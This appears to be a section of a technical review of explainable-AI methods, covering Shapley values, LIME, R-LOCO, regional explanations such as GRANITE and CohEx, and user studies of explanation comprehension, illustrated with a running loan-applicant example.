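At the input (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0, −0.5), the output is 0.4 and no change in $X_3$ or $X_4$ affects it, but both features still get nonzero Shapley values. If $X_3$ is set before $X_6$, half of the reference data still have a positive $X_6$, so the average output rises by 0.4. If $X_3$ is set after $X_6$, the output doesn't change. Averaging over all orders gives $X_3$ a Shapley value of 0.2. The same calculation gives $X_1$ only 0.15, so the two features that have no effect here rank above the two whose sum is the output. Sampling noise and correlation between features don't cause this ranking.

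LIME has a similar problem if its neighbourhood extends across $X_6 = 0$. The surrogate's coefficient for $X_3$ is then the weighted share of samples with a positive $X_6$. A narrow enough neighbourhood would avoid this, so the criticism of LIME depends on the kernel width. (The paper's own LIME test is unclear. With the coefficients it prints, the model never uses $X_1$ or $X_3$, so their non-zero scores would have to be sampling noise.)

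Amoukou and Brunel say this violates the basic principle that a method should give no importance to features that neither influence the output nor depend on features that do. But $X_3$ influences the output for half of all inputs, so the principle is violated only if "influence" means influence near the explained input. Shapley values do give zero to $X_5$, which the function never uses. Someone who asks why the output differs from the average may accept some credit for $X_3$, but that credit doesn't help someone who wants to change the output.

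### Grouping observations by importance

Their alternative, R-LOCO, builds on leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance, which measures how much worse predictions become without a feature. Let $f_0$ be a model trained on all features, $f_{-j}$ one trained without feature $j$, and $V$ a score for the quality of a prediction. For an observation with features $x$ and outcome $y$,

$$\Delta_j(x,y) = V(f_0(x),y) - V(f_{-j}(x),y).$$

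For numerical outcomes, $V$ is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the outcome. For classes, it is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Ordinary LOCO averages $\Delta_j$ over the whole data set, while R-LOCO averages it within groups:

1. Record inputs together with the outputs of the model to be explained. Train $f_0$ and every $f_{-j}$ on part of this record.
2. Compute the list $(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_p)$ for each observation in another part.
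3. Cluster the observations by these lists, not by their feature values. The default algorithm, affinity propagation, determines the number of clusters itself.
4. Average the lists in each cluster. This average is the explanation for every member.
5. Assign a new input to the cluster whose members are closest to it in feature values.

In the switch example, the average list (leaving out the constant variance) is (1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3) where $X_6$ is negative and (0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3) where it is positive. Clustering by feature values would find this division only by chance, because all six features are spread equally widely.

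Members of a group can be far apart in input space. The inputs (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, 0, −0.5) and (−0.9, −0.9, 0, 0, 0, −0.5) have outputs of 1.8 and −1.8 but identical importance lists, because squaring the errors removes their sign. The list therefore shows which features matter for an input, but not whether they raised or lowered the output.

This also causes trouble in the fifth step, which again uses distances between feature values. If a group has members at 0.9 and −0.9 on some feature, its average distance from a new input at 0.9 is 0.9. A group concentrated at 0 is just as close, even though its members may have very different importance lists. The published rule also compares total distances, which favours groups with few members, but it was presumably meant to compare averages.

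### How well R-LOCO finds the relevant features

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three artificial functions where they knew which features mattered at each input. The first is the switch function, the second is similar but has curved terms, and the third adds up products of features controlled by two switches. They left the switching features out of the evaluation. If $k$ features mattered at an input, they counted how many of them were among the method's top $k$. The table gives the share found, averaged over 50 runs.

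| Method | Switch function | Curved terms | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true groups | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustered by feature values | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LOCO, whole data set | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

R-LOCO did best, and the second row shows that most of its remaining errors come from the clustering. The number of clusters made little difference for the switch function, where k-means with 2 to 20 clusters scored between 96% and 98%. This fits a theorem in the paper. If a cluster lies entirely within one linear piece of the function, its scores for the non-switching features depend only on that piece, so splitting a piece into several clusters does not make those scores worse.

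The result for SHAP on the switch function is hard to believe. The exact Shapley value is three quarters of the feature's value for $X_1$ and $X_2$, a quarter for $X_3$ and $X_4$, and zero for $X_5$. If the features are evenly spread, SHAP should fill about 80% of the top two places with the right features. The reported 41% is about what random guessing among the five features would give, and the paper does not explain the gap. The true advantage of R-LOCO on this function is probably closer to 17 percentage points than to 56.

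The method can also fail completely. For $f = X_2 \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(X_1)$, where the effect of $X_2$ changes sign with $X_1$, both features have an importance of $X_2^2$ on both sides of $X_1 = 0$, so clustering cannot separate the two sides. Adding the signed differences $f - f_{-j}$ to the list, as Amoukou and Brunel suggest, does not separate them either, contrary to their claim, because both differences equal the output $f$. The extended list is $(f^2, f^2, f, f)$, which is the same for any two inputs with the same output, including (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5).

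On real data, they set each method's top-ranked features to zero and measured how much the model's error grew. R-LOCO did best on a diabetes data set. On Californian house prices, it did best for the top three features, but a tree-based regional method from 2024 did slightly better beyond that. Averaging SHAP values within clusters did not beat ordinary SHAP on the diabetes data, which supports their doubts about clustering SHAP values. Setting features to zero can produce unrealistic inputs, so these results are weaker evidence than those from the artificial functions.

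### Regions where attribution methods agree

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) presented the tree-based method in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*. They noted that different attribution methods often disagree about the same model, and traced this to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another.

With the reference (1, 1), applicant A's Shapley values are (−0.45, −0.35). Each value averages two changes in the score, one with the other margin at the reference and one with it at A's value. Partial dependence plots use only the first change, averaged over the reference data, which gives (−0.8, −0.7), while permutation importance uses only the second, which gives (−0.1, 0). For the plain sum $x_1 + x_2$, which has no interaction, all three methods give (−0.8, −0.7).

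Laberge and colleagues therefore divide the inputs with a decision tree, choosing each split to minimise interaction within the regions. They then explain each region using only reference data from that region. Their first example is a model that returns $x_0$ if $x_1 \ge 0$ and $x_2$ otherwise. The tree split the inputs at $x_1 = 0.02$, and the three methods agreed closely on each side.

Smaller regions make agreement easier simply because predictions differ less from their regional average, which shrinks all attributions and the differences between them. Laberge and colleagues found that even random trees reduced disagreement, so they compared 540 of their own trees with random trees and with ordinary regression trees fitted to the model's output. The comparison covered random forests and boosted trees on six data sets. The regression trees produced the smallest attributions, but the trees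 that targeted interactions reduced disagreement the most. This is good evidence that the choice of regions matters, not only their size.

Laberge and Pequignot also worked on *GRANITE* (January 2026), which treats the 2024 method as a special case. It adds a second cause of disagreement, dependence between features. GRANITE can therefore also look for regions where it hardly matters whether a method fills in absent features from all the data or only from matching data. The algorithm works as follows:

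1. Take a sample of data points, such as 1,000. For each feature, combine every point's value of that feature with every point's values of the others, and store the model's prediction for each combination.
2. To explain a candidate region, average only the stored predictions for which both points lie in the region. This restricts the reference data without running the model again.
3. For each feature, try up to 39 thresholds, and choose the split that leaves the least disagreement between two selected attribution methods.
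4. Repeat within each part, up to a maximum depth and with at least 20 points per region. Undo splits that reduce disagreement too little to justify another region.

The main experiments used hourly bike rentals. When GRANITE targeted interactions, it separated working days from days off and then split by hour. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on days off. The table shows how much disagreement between local effects remained on test data, as a percentage of the disagreement without division.

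| Cause of disagreement | Model | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | Boosted trees | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| | Neural network | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| | Random forest | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| Dependence | Boosted trees | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| | Neural network | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| | Random forest | 37% | 18% | 16% |

The reductions are large, but the table includes no random trees, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from smaller attributions.

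Dividing the input space can also lower the average disagreement without helping some people. Suppose both loan margins are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a tree splits each at 0. Of the four resulting boxes, the two where the margins have different signs do not contain the fold. The average squared disagreement from interactions falls to 12.5% of its original value, which is similar to the drop in the bike data. But A and B are both in the box where both margins are positive, and the fold runs through it. With reference data from this box, their Shapley values are about (−0.10, −0.03) and (−0.03, −0.10), so their rankings are still opposite.

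If a tree keeps halving both margins in every region that still contains the fold, it needs 22 regions before A and B are in regions without it. *GRANITE* warns that smoothly varying effects may require many regions. A sharp bend can also require many if it runs diagonally, as the fold in the loan model does.

In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad reduce disagreement by grouping features instead of inputs. If the bank treats the two margins as one feature, it gets an attribution of −0.8 for both A and B with the reference (1, 1). This attribution is stable but doesn't show which margin matters.

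### Recomputing importance within cohorts

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, call their groups cohorts and set out what a good grouping should achieve:

- The local attributions in a cohort should be close to the cohort's average.
- There should be few cohorts.
- Cohorts should occupy separate regions of the input space, so that one can describe who belongs to them.
- The explanation should depend only on how the model behaves inside the cohort.
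- The cohorts should stay the same when the algorithm runs again, and adding one more case should hardly change a cohort's explanation.

Clustering SHAP values fails the third criterion, because two very different cases can have similar attributions. It also fails the fourth, because the SHAP values depend on reference data from outside the cohort. CohEx starts from randomly chosen centres and assigns each case to the closest one. It then recomputes every attribution using only the case's own cohort as reference data, and moves, adds or removes centres to make the attributions within each cohort more similar. It repeats these two steps until the result stops improving, and keeps the best result from several starts.

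Meng and colleagues compared CohEx with VINE, with REPID (a tree-based method from 2022), and with a version of their own method that computes the attributions only once. The table gives the results for SHAP values on the bike data. To measure outside influence, they randomly changed the model's predictions outside each cohort and recorded how much the explanation changed. Repeatability is 100% if two runs produce the same cohorts and about 0% if they agree no more than by chance.

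| Method | Spread within cohorts | Outside influence | Change from one added case | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 3.08 | 80% |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 2.11 | 100% |
| Attributions computed once | 0.48 | 3.19 | 2.60 | 39% |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 44% |

Recomputing the attributions clearly reduces outside influence. But CohEx's cohorts differ considerably from run to run, so a bank that reran the algorithm might give the same applicant a different explanation. With LIME instead of SHAP, repeatability on the bike data was almost zero for all four methods. The first three measures also favour small attributions, and SHAP values shrink when the reference data come from a smaller group. Meng and colleagues did not include random cohorts, which would have shown how much this affects the scores.

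CohEx's borders can run diagonally, which a tree's cannot. With centres at A and B, the border is the line $x_1 = x_2$, exactly on the fold. But if both margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only A's own cohort is used as reference data, the Shapley values for A are still about (−0.08, −0.06), although the debt margin has no effect anywhere in that cohort. This happens because SHAP combines A's debt margin of 0.3 with another member's income margin of, say, 0.5, and the resulting applicant is on the other side of the fold. Such combinations would always stay inside a box. The guarantee from Laberge and colleagues that the methods agree therefore requires the model to be free of interactions on a whole box containing the reference data.

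### What a person near an edge receives

R-LOCO and CohEx give every input in a region the same explanation, so two neighbours can get different explanations only if they fall in different regions. GRANITE and the method of Laberge and colleagues can still explain each input separately, as A and B show, because the region determines only the reference data.

In both cases, the explanation can change abruptly at the edge. In the example with 22 boxes, an applicant with margins (0.249, 0.3) falls in a box where income margins run from 0 to 0.25 and average 0.125, so the Shapley value for income is +0.124. If the income margin rises to 0.251, the applicant moves to a box where income margins run from 0.25 to 0.5, and the value becomes −0.063. The score has risen by 0.002, but income has changed from a strength to a weakness. Both values are correct, because the applicant's income margin is among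 the highest in the first box and among the lowest in the second. Laberge and colleagues warn that such jumps are artefacts of the division and do not indicate jumps in the model.

A slightly misplaced edge between regions also affects the people closest to it. In the paper's first example, the model switches at 0 but the tree switches at 0.02. For the 1% of inputs in between, the regional explanation attributes the output to $x_2$, although the model uses $x_0$.

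None of these methods searches for the decision boundary itself, but R-LOCO can find parts of it if it scores predictions by whether the class is right. Suppose 80% of applicants meet each of the bank's two requirements, independently of each other. Without the income margin, the best prediction for someone who meets the debt requirement is approval. This is wrong only for applicants refused because of income alone, so they get (1, 0). By the same reasoning, those refused because of debt alone get (0, 1). These attributions are useful to both groups, but everyone else gets (0, 0), including A and B. An applicant at (−0.01, −0.01), who narrowly misses both requirements, is therefore in the same group as applicants who comfortably meet both.

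A tree that targets disagreement has a different problem when the bank explains the decision instead of the score. Three boxes are then enough: a negative income margin, a positive income margin with a negative debt margin, and two positive margins. The decision is constant in each box, so every attribution method gives zero to both features for every applicant, and the methods agree perfectly without explaining anything. Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that their whole approach assumes more agreement is better. Agreement shows that the choice between these methods makes no difference in a region, which is useful to know, but the methods can all be uninformative, or all wrong if they rely on the same unsuitable reference data.

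In this example, the useful information is in the rules that define the boxes. Someone with margins of (0.01, 2) can see from these rules that approval requires two positive margins and that only the income margin is close to the limit. R-LOCO's groups are harder to use this way because they have no such rules. Amoukou and Brunel fitted a small decision tree to describe the groups for the switch function, and it correctly split on $X_6$ first. But the tree as printed gives most inputs with a positive $X_6$ the same label as inputs with a negative $X_6$, so a reader could not tell from it which explanation applies.

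## What several explanations cost the user

A person who receives several explanations of one prediction must read more and work out which explanation applies. No published user study appears to have compared giving people several explanations of an input's neighbourhood with giving them one, so the evidence on how people cope is indirect. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with LIME and SHAP near a decision boundary.

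### What people understood near the boundary

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, recruited 47 people with a background in data science and analysed the answers of 46. Of these, 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP explanations. Only 12 had used such tools before. The model was a small neural network that used five features to classify Boston homes as low, medium or high priced. Jalali and colleagues renamed the features F1 to F5 because participants in a trial run had relied on their own beliefs about features such as the crime rate.

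Each participant completed three assignments:

1. Study the explanations of three low-price homes. Then answer four questions about each of two other low-price homes, such as which two features mattered most. The model was more confident about the first of these homes than about the second, which Jalali and colleagues took to be closer to the decision boundary.
2. Study one explained home from each price class, then predict the model's output for two homes that it misclassified.
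3. Answer the same questions about the same two homes again, this time with additional explanations of misclassified and counterfactual examples close to the boundary.

A correct answer generally earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1, and "I do not know" scored 0. The table shows the average scores in the first assignment.

| Method | Home far from the boundary | Home near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
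| SHAP | 8.18 | 5.55 |
| LIME | 5.42 | 6.00 |

(Four questions at 2 points each would total only 8, so the question about two features presumably counted for more.) The fall for SHAP was statistically significant, but the small rise for LIME was not. So SHAP users did better than LIME users far from the boundary and about equally well near it.

Jalali and colleagues conclude that SHAP explanations are harder to comprehend near the boundary. However, participants never saw explanations of the two homes they were asked about and had to infer what mattered for them from explanations of three other homes. If the SHAP values near the boundary differed from those three explanations, someone who read the charts perfectly would still have answered wrongly. The lower score could therefore reflect unstable attributions as much as confusing charts.

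There was also only one home at each distance, so any other difference between the two could have caused the result. Everyone answered the questions about the distant home first. Practice should have raised the score for the nearer home, so it cannot explain why that score was lower, although tiredness might. Jalali and colleagues asked 20 participants which home was harder. Fifteen chose the distant one, yet none of those 15 answered the questions about the nearer one correctly.

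The additional examples in the third assignment seemed to help. The next table shows how often participants correctly predicted the model's output.

| Method | Before the additional examples | After |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 15 of 44 answers (34%) | 23 of 44 (52%) |
| LIME | 20 of 48 answers (42%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

Part of this gain may come from practice, because participants answered the same questions about the same homes twice and no group repeated them without new explanations. The evidence that SHAP improved the overall score is also weaker than reported (p = 0.030). That p-value matches a test for two separate groups, but Jalali and colleagues applied the test to scores from the same people after adjusting for each person's average, which inflates the test statistic by a factor of about 1.4. After correction, the p-value is about 0.13 for SHAP and 0.006 for LIME. The fall near the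 boundary remains significant.

The study cannot show whether clustered explanations help or confuse people. Each explanation described a different home, so nobody had to choose between several explanations of the same prediction or interpret the share of neighbours in each group. The third assignment came closest to testing this because it added explanations from around the boundary, and its results suggest that people can learn from them.

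In the same study, eight SHAP users found the charts very confusing, and one complained of "too many bars and numbers", although all eight scored higher than before. SHAP's charts also changed scale from one home to the next, so some participants mistook a long bar for a large effect. LIME users were confused when the same feature appeared with different ranges, such as F1 between 0.26 and 0.36 for one low-price home and below 0.26 for another. A display of several groups would always present such differences, so it should at least use one scale throughout.

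### What people read into an easy explanation

A single explanation also causes problems, because people draw conclusions from it that it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants interpreted explanations of a model that predicts the risk of a chronic disease. The model was a logistic regression for 101 participants and a decision tree for the other 99.

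Each participant saw four explanations. The first was a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall. The second was a map of how one person's prediction would change as two features varied. The third was a counterfactual, such as "had your glucose been 150 and your BMI 30, the prediction would have been low risk", and the last was the model itself. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the statements could be judged from the explanation, so the correct answer for the other was always "cannot infer".

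| Explanation | Correct on what it stated | Correct on what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the regression coefficients in the paper. Guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so for three of the four explanations people did worse than chance on questions about what was missing. They may simply have been reluctant to answer "cannot infer". It was correct four times out of eight, but they chose it fewer than two times on average. But they found the bar chart and the map the easiest to understand, and with the bar chart, those who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

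Both models were simple enough for Xuan and colleagues to guarantee that the explanations were accurate, so the mistakes came from the readers. The bar chart showed how important each feature was, but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants nevertheless had to judge, for example, whether raising BMI and insulin would raise that risk. R-LOCO's regional lists have no signs either, so they would probably lead readers to make the same mistake.

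The results don't clearly favour giving one explanation or several. If the bank tells applicant A only that income matters, A may infer that debt will never matter. If the bank adds that debt matters for 28% of similar applicants, A may think there is a 28% chance that debt determined the score, although A's debt margin has no effect on the score. Xuan and colleagues tested neither kind of message.

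### Scope, effort and overreliance

An explanation can also make people accept wrong predictions, which researchers call overreliance. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments in which people had advice from a model, one with 146 participants assessing loan applications and the other with 96 screening job candidates. Some participants saw each feature's contribution to the prediction, and others saw what Cau and Spano call a model-centric explanation.

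When the model was right, people who saw feature contributions made better decisions. The coefficients imply that correct decisions rose from 49% to 59% when the model's reported confidence was low and from 73% to 81% when it was high, although the text gives a gain of about 6%. The model's confidence had a larger effect than the feature contributions.

Wrong predictions with low confidence are more relevant here because they tend to lie close to the decision boundary. For these, the effect of feature contributions depended on people's need for cognition, a measure of how much they enjoy demanding thought. Among people with a low score, overreliance was 11% with feature contributions and 28% with the model-centric explanation. Among those with a high score, it was 24% and 17% respectively. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may use the details to convince themselves that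 the model's answer is right.

This finding is tentative because it rests on 133 decisions and a p-value of 0.041, and the percentages do not match the published coefficients, which imply rates between 62% and 81% for the hiring task. The comparison of scope is also unclear, because the model-centric explanation in the loan experiment was an anchor, an if-then rule that preserves an individual prediction. An anchor covers every input that meets its conditions, so it resembles a regional explanation more than a summary of the whole model.

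Other experiments also suggest that people can find an explanation more useful without making better decisions. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who trusted the system more and found its explanations more useful were less likely to reject correct advice but more likely to accept wrong advice, and the two effects cancelled out. Better understanding and trust partly explained the increase in overreliance. However, people who objectively understood the features better also made better decisions. A bank should therefore test what applicants can work out from an explanation, not only whether they like it.

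*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactuals that give a single value for each feature with counterfactuals that give an interval. Only the intervals made people rely on the model significantly more than they did without an explanation, and this effect disappeared when the experimenters hid key features. An interval covers many inputs at once, so richer information about nearby inputs can change how much people rely on the model, though greater reliance is an improvement only when the model is right.

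According to Xuan and colleagues, a 2023 study by Bove and colleagues found that showing people several counterfactual examples increased their objective understanding and satisfaction. However, each of those examples is a possible course of action, so a person can pick one and ignore the rest. A person cannot choose among the attributions of neighbouring groups in this way, because at most one of them describes the person's own position.

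### Model calls and numbers to read

Suppose a bank explains one applicant with a method like LIME that uses 2,000 model calls. To see how the explanation varies nearby, it could run the same method on 500 neighbours:

$$500 \times 2{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ calls.}$$

At a thousandth of a second per call, the single explanation takes 2 seconds and the 500 explanations take almost 17 minutes. Gradients are much faster, since a neural network needs only about one forward and one backward pass per neighbour.

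Fitting one surrogate per group avoids most of the extra computation. All the surrogates can reuse the model's outputs on a single set of 2,000 samples, so the number of model calls does not grow with the number of groups. This works only if the bank can find the groups without computing an attribution for every sample, as LEMNA's mixture of linear models does.

Making fewer calls reduces the precision of the estimates. A group with 5% of the samples has only 100 of them to estimate ten coefficients and an intercept. To give that group 2,000 samples, the bank would need 40,000 calls, which is still only 4% of a million. The bank also needs new samples to check whether the groups improve the fit.

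Trying another number of groups requires no more calls, but trying another radius usually does. If the samples are spread evenly through a ball in ten dimensions, a ball with half the radius contains about one sample in a thousand, so the bank could reuse about two of the original 2,000.

Even when the explanations take less computation, the user has just as many numbers to read. With ten features, one explanation has 10 coefficients, while explanations for three groups have 30, plus each group's share of the samples. If the groups differ in only two features, the bank can list the eight shared coefficients once and the other two separately for each group, which reduces the 30 coefficients to 14. But it must decide how similar two coefficients have to be to count as equal, and a reader who sees only the shortened table can't check that decision.

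### Choosing, applying and reporting the groups

Someone has to set the radius and the number of groups, and applicants can rarely do this themselves, although the shares they receive depend on both. A radius has a clear meaning if it matches the changes a person could realistically make. If an applicant can improve a margin by at most 0.3 within a year, that limit justifies a radius of 0.3 better than a software default would.

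The applicant then has to know which explanation applies now and which will apply after a change. Marking the current group shows only which one applies now. Suppose the bank refuses a new applicant, C, who has margins of (−0.2, −0.1) and a score of −0.2. C is in the income group, but raising the income margin by more than 0.1 moves C to the debt group. To plan for this, C needs the rule that separates the groups, which is that the smaller margin determines the score, and a list of coefficients and shares doesn't include it.

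Conflicting advice can also confuse people and make them reject the whole explanation, as Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) warn in *Why do explanations fail?* They distinguish instability from competing explanations, where a single explanation contains contradictory parts, and warn that people may take instability as evidence that the model is unfair. If A and B each received one explanation, they would notice the contradiction only if they compared their letters. Clustering puts the contradiction in both letters, where each of them can see it but has to resolve it.

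A bank that can produce several explanations can choose the one that suits it. For example, a lender that sells debt-consolidation loans might print only the explanation in which debt matters. It could also try different settings until it gets an explanation it likes. Five radii, one to four groups and two attribution methods give 40 combinations, and the applicant sees only the result. Bove and colleagues describe this risk for cases where the developer's and user's interests conflict.

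A bank that gives a single explanation has this freedom too, because it can choose the kernel width or the reference data. It can limit the freedom by fixing all settings before it sees the application, stating them in the letter, and reporting every group above a set share. An auditor could then rerun the method. The bank would still have some control over emphasis through the order of the groups, since people may read only the first.

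### What it costs to hide a real conflict

For C, a single explanation leads to bad advice. The gradient is (1, 0), so C might raise the income margin by 0.25 and expect a score of 0.05, enough for approval. C's margins would then be (0.05, −0.1), so the score would be −0.1 and the bank would refuse again.

An averaged explanation doesn't help, because like each single explanation, it predicts an approval that C can never get by raising income alone. If the bank reports (0.5, 0.5), C might raise the income margin by 0.5 and again expect a score of 0.05. The real score would still be −0.1 because the debt margin hasn't changed, so C would have done twice as much work and still be refused.

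For C, both group explanations and the rule that separates them are worth the extra reading, because they show that approval requires raising the income margin by more than 0.2 and the debt margin by more than 0.1. For an applicant at (−0.2, 3), the second explanation and the rule would be a distraction, because raising the income margin by slightly more than 0.2 secures approval and no realistic change makes debt relevant. The benefit therefore depends on both how close the fold is and whether it lies between the applicant and the point they want to reach.

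An auditor who sees only a smoothed explanation, which hides the conflict, may also miss an abrupt change in the model's behaviour. Bove and colleagues point out that such a change can come from a lack of robustness. The case for showing several explanations is therefore stronger for auditors than for applicants, because auditors have more time and are looking for faults.

### Complementary explanations

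In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second explanation that corrects the mistakes people are likely to make with the first. They consider a list of warnings impractical because every explanation leaves out too much to list. A guarantee region removes the need for such a list by showing where an explanation holds, but it doesn't explain what happens outside that region.

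The second explanation should add something new, preferably at a different level of detail, without repeating too much. It should also share enough with the first for a reader to connect the two. Xuan and colleagues express this with three quantities. $H(X)$ is the amount of intelligible information in explanation $X$, $I(X;Y)$ is the information that $X$ and $Y$ share, and

$$IG(Y,X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

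is what $Y$ adds to $X$. The shared information should be small but not zero.

Their main example pairs a feature attribution with a counterfactual, which works well for C. The attribution (1, 0) identifies income as the feature that currently limits the score. The counterfactual, the smallest change that brings C to the threshold, is +0.2 in the income margin and +0.1 in the debt margin, which shows that debt matters too. C reads only four numbers and needs no radius or number of groups.

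The counterfactual is also more stable than the gradient here. An applicant at (−0.1, −0.2), on the other side of the fold, has the opposite gradient but needs a change of +0.1 and +0.2. The two applicants' required changes differ by exactly as much as the applicants themselves do. Counterfactuals differ more sharply for approved applicants such as A and B, for whom they show how approval could be lost. The smallest change that would lose approval is a fall of 0.2 in the income margin for A and in the debt margin for B.

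The framework can also help users decide whether a second group is worth showing. Xuan and colleagues note that a regional importance score doesn't show how importance varies between regions. Another group's explanation would add that information. For a linear model, a second group's surrogate would take time to read but add no information.

These quantities are hard to calculate in practice. Xuan and colleagues suggest estimating $H$ from features such as the length of an explanation, but give no formula a bank could use to compare two pairs. They had not yet tested whether complementary explanations reduce misunderstanding, and they acknowledge that complex pairs might harm trust and increase mental effort.

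### XALIGN

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a visual tool that presents disagreement between explanation methods as information. It shows the decision rules of a random forest next to attributions from LIME, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models. Each row is a feature, and each cell is a range of its values. The colour shows the average attribution of the test inputs in that range, and the size of the square shows how many of the forest's rules use that range.

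In German credit data, all three attribution methods agreed on the effect of having other instalment plans, but the rules showed the opposite effect. The methods and the rules all agreed that savings below 100 marks raised the predicted risk. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues would therefore trust the savings pattern more and investigate the instalment pattern. They caution that agreement does not prove that the model is right.

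Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the three estimate Shapley values. A large square can mislead too, because the forest may use a range of values in many rules that apply to hardly any inputs, as Kathirgamanathan and colleagues acknowledge.

XALIGN compares methods rather than groups of neighbours, and its averages can hide conflicts like the one between A and B. Suppose both loan margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each cell shows an average gradient. One cell covers applicants with income margins between 0.2 and 0.3, another covers those with debt margins in that range, and both show an average of 0.75. A and B each belong to both cells, so the display is the same for them although their gradients are opposite.

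The user has a lot to read. With ten ranges per feature, the seven numerical features of the credit data alone produce 210 coloured cells across the three methods.

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues evaluated the tool in interviews with two visualisation experts and a meteorologist, using a model of weather data. All three said it would help them avoid trusting a prediction too much. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The meteorologist, who knew less about explanation methods, had more trouble connecting the rules with the attributions. Most loan officers would probably have the same trouble.
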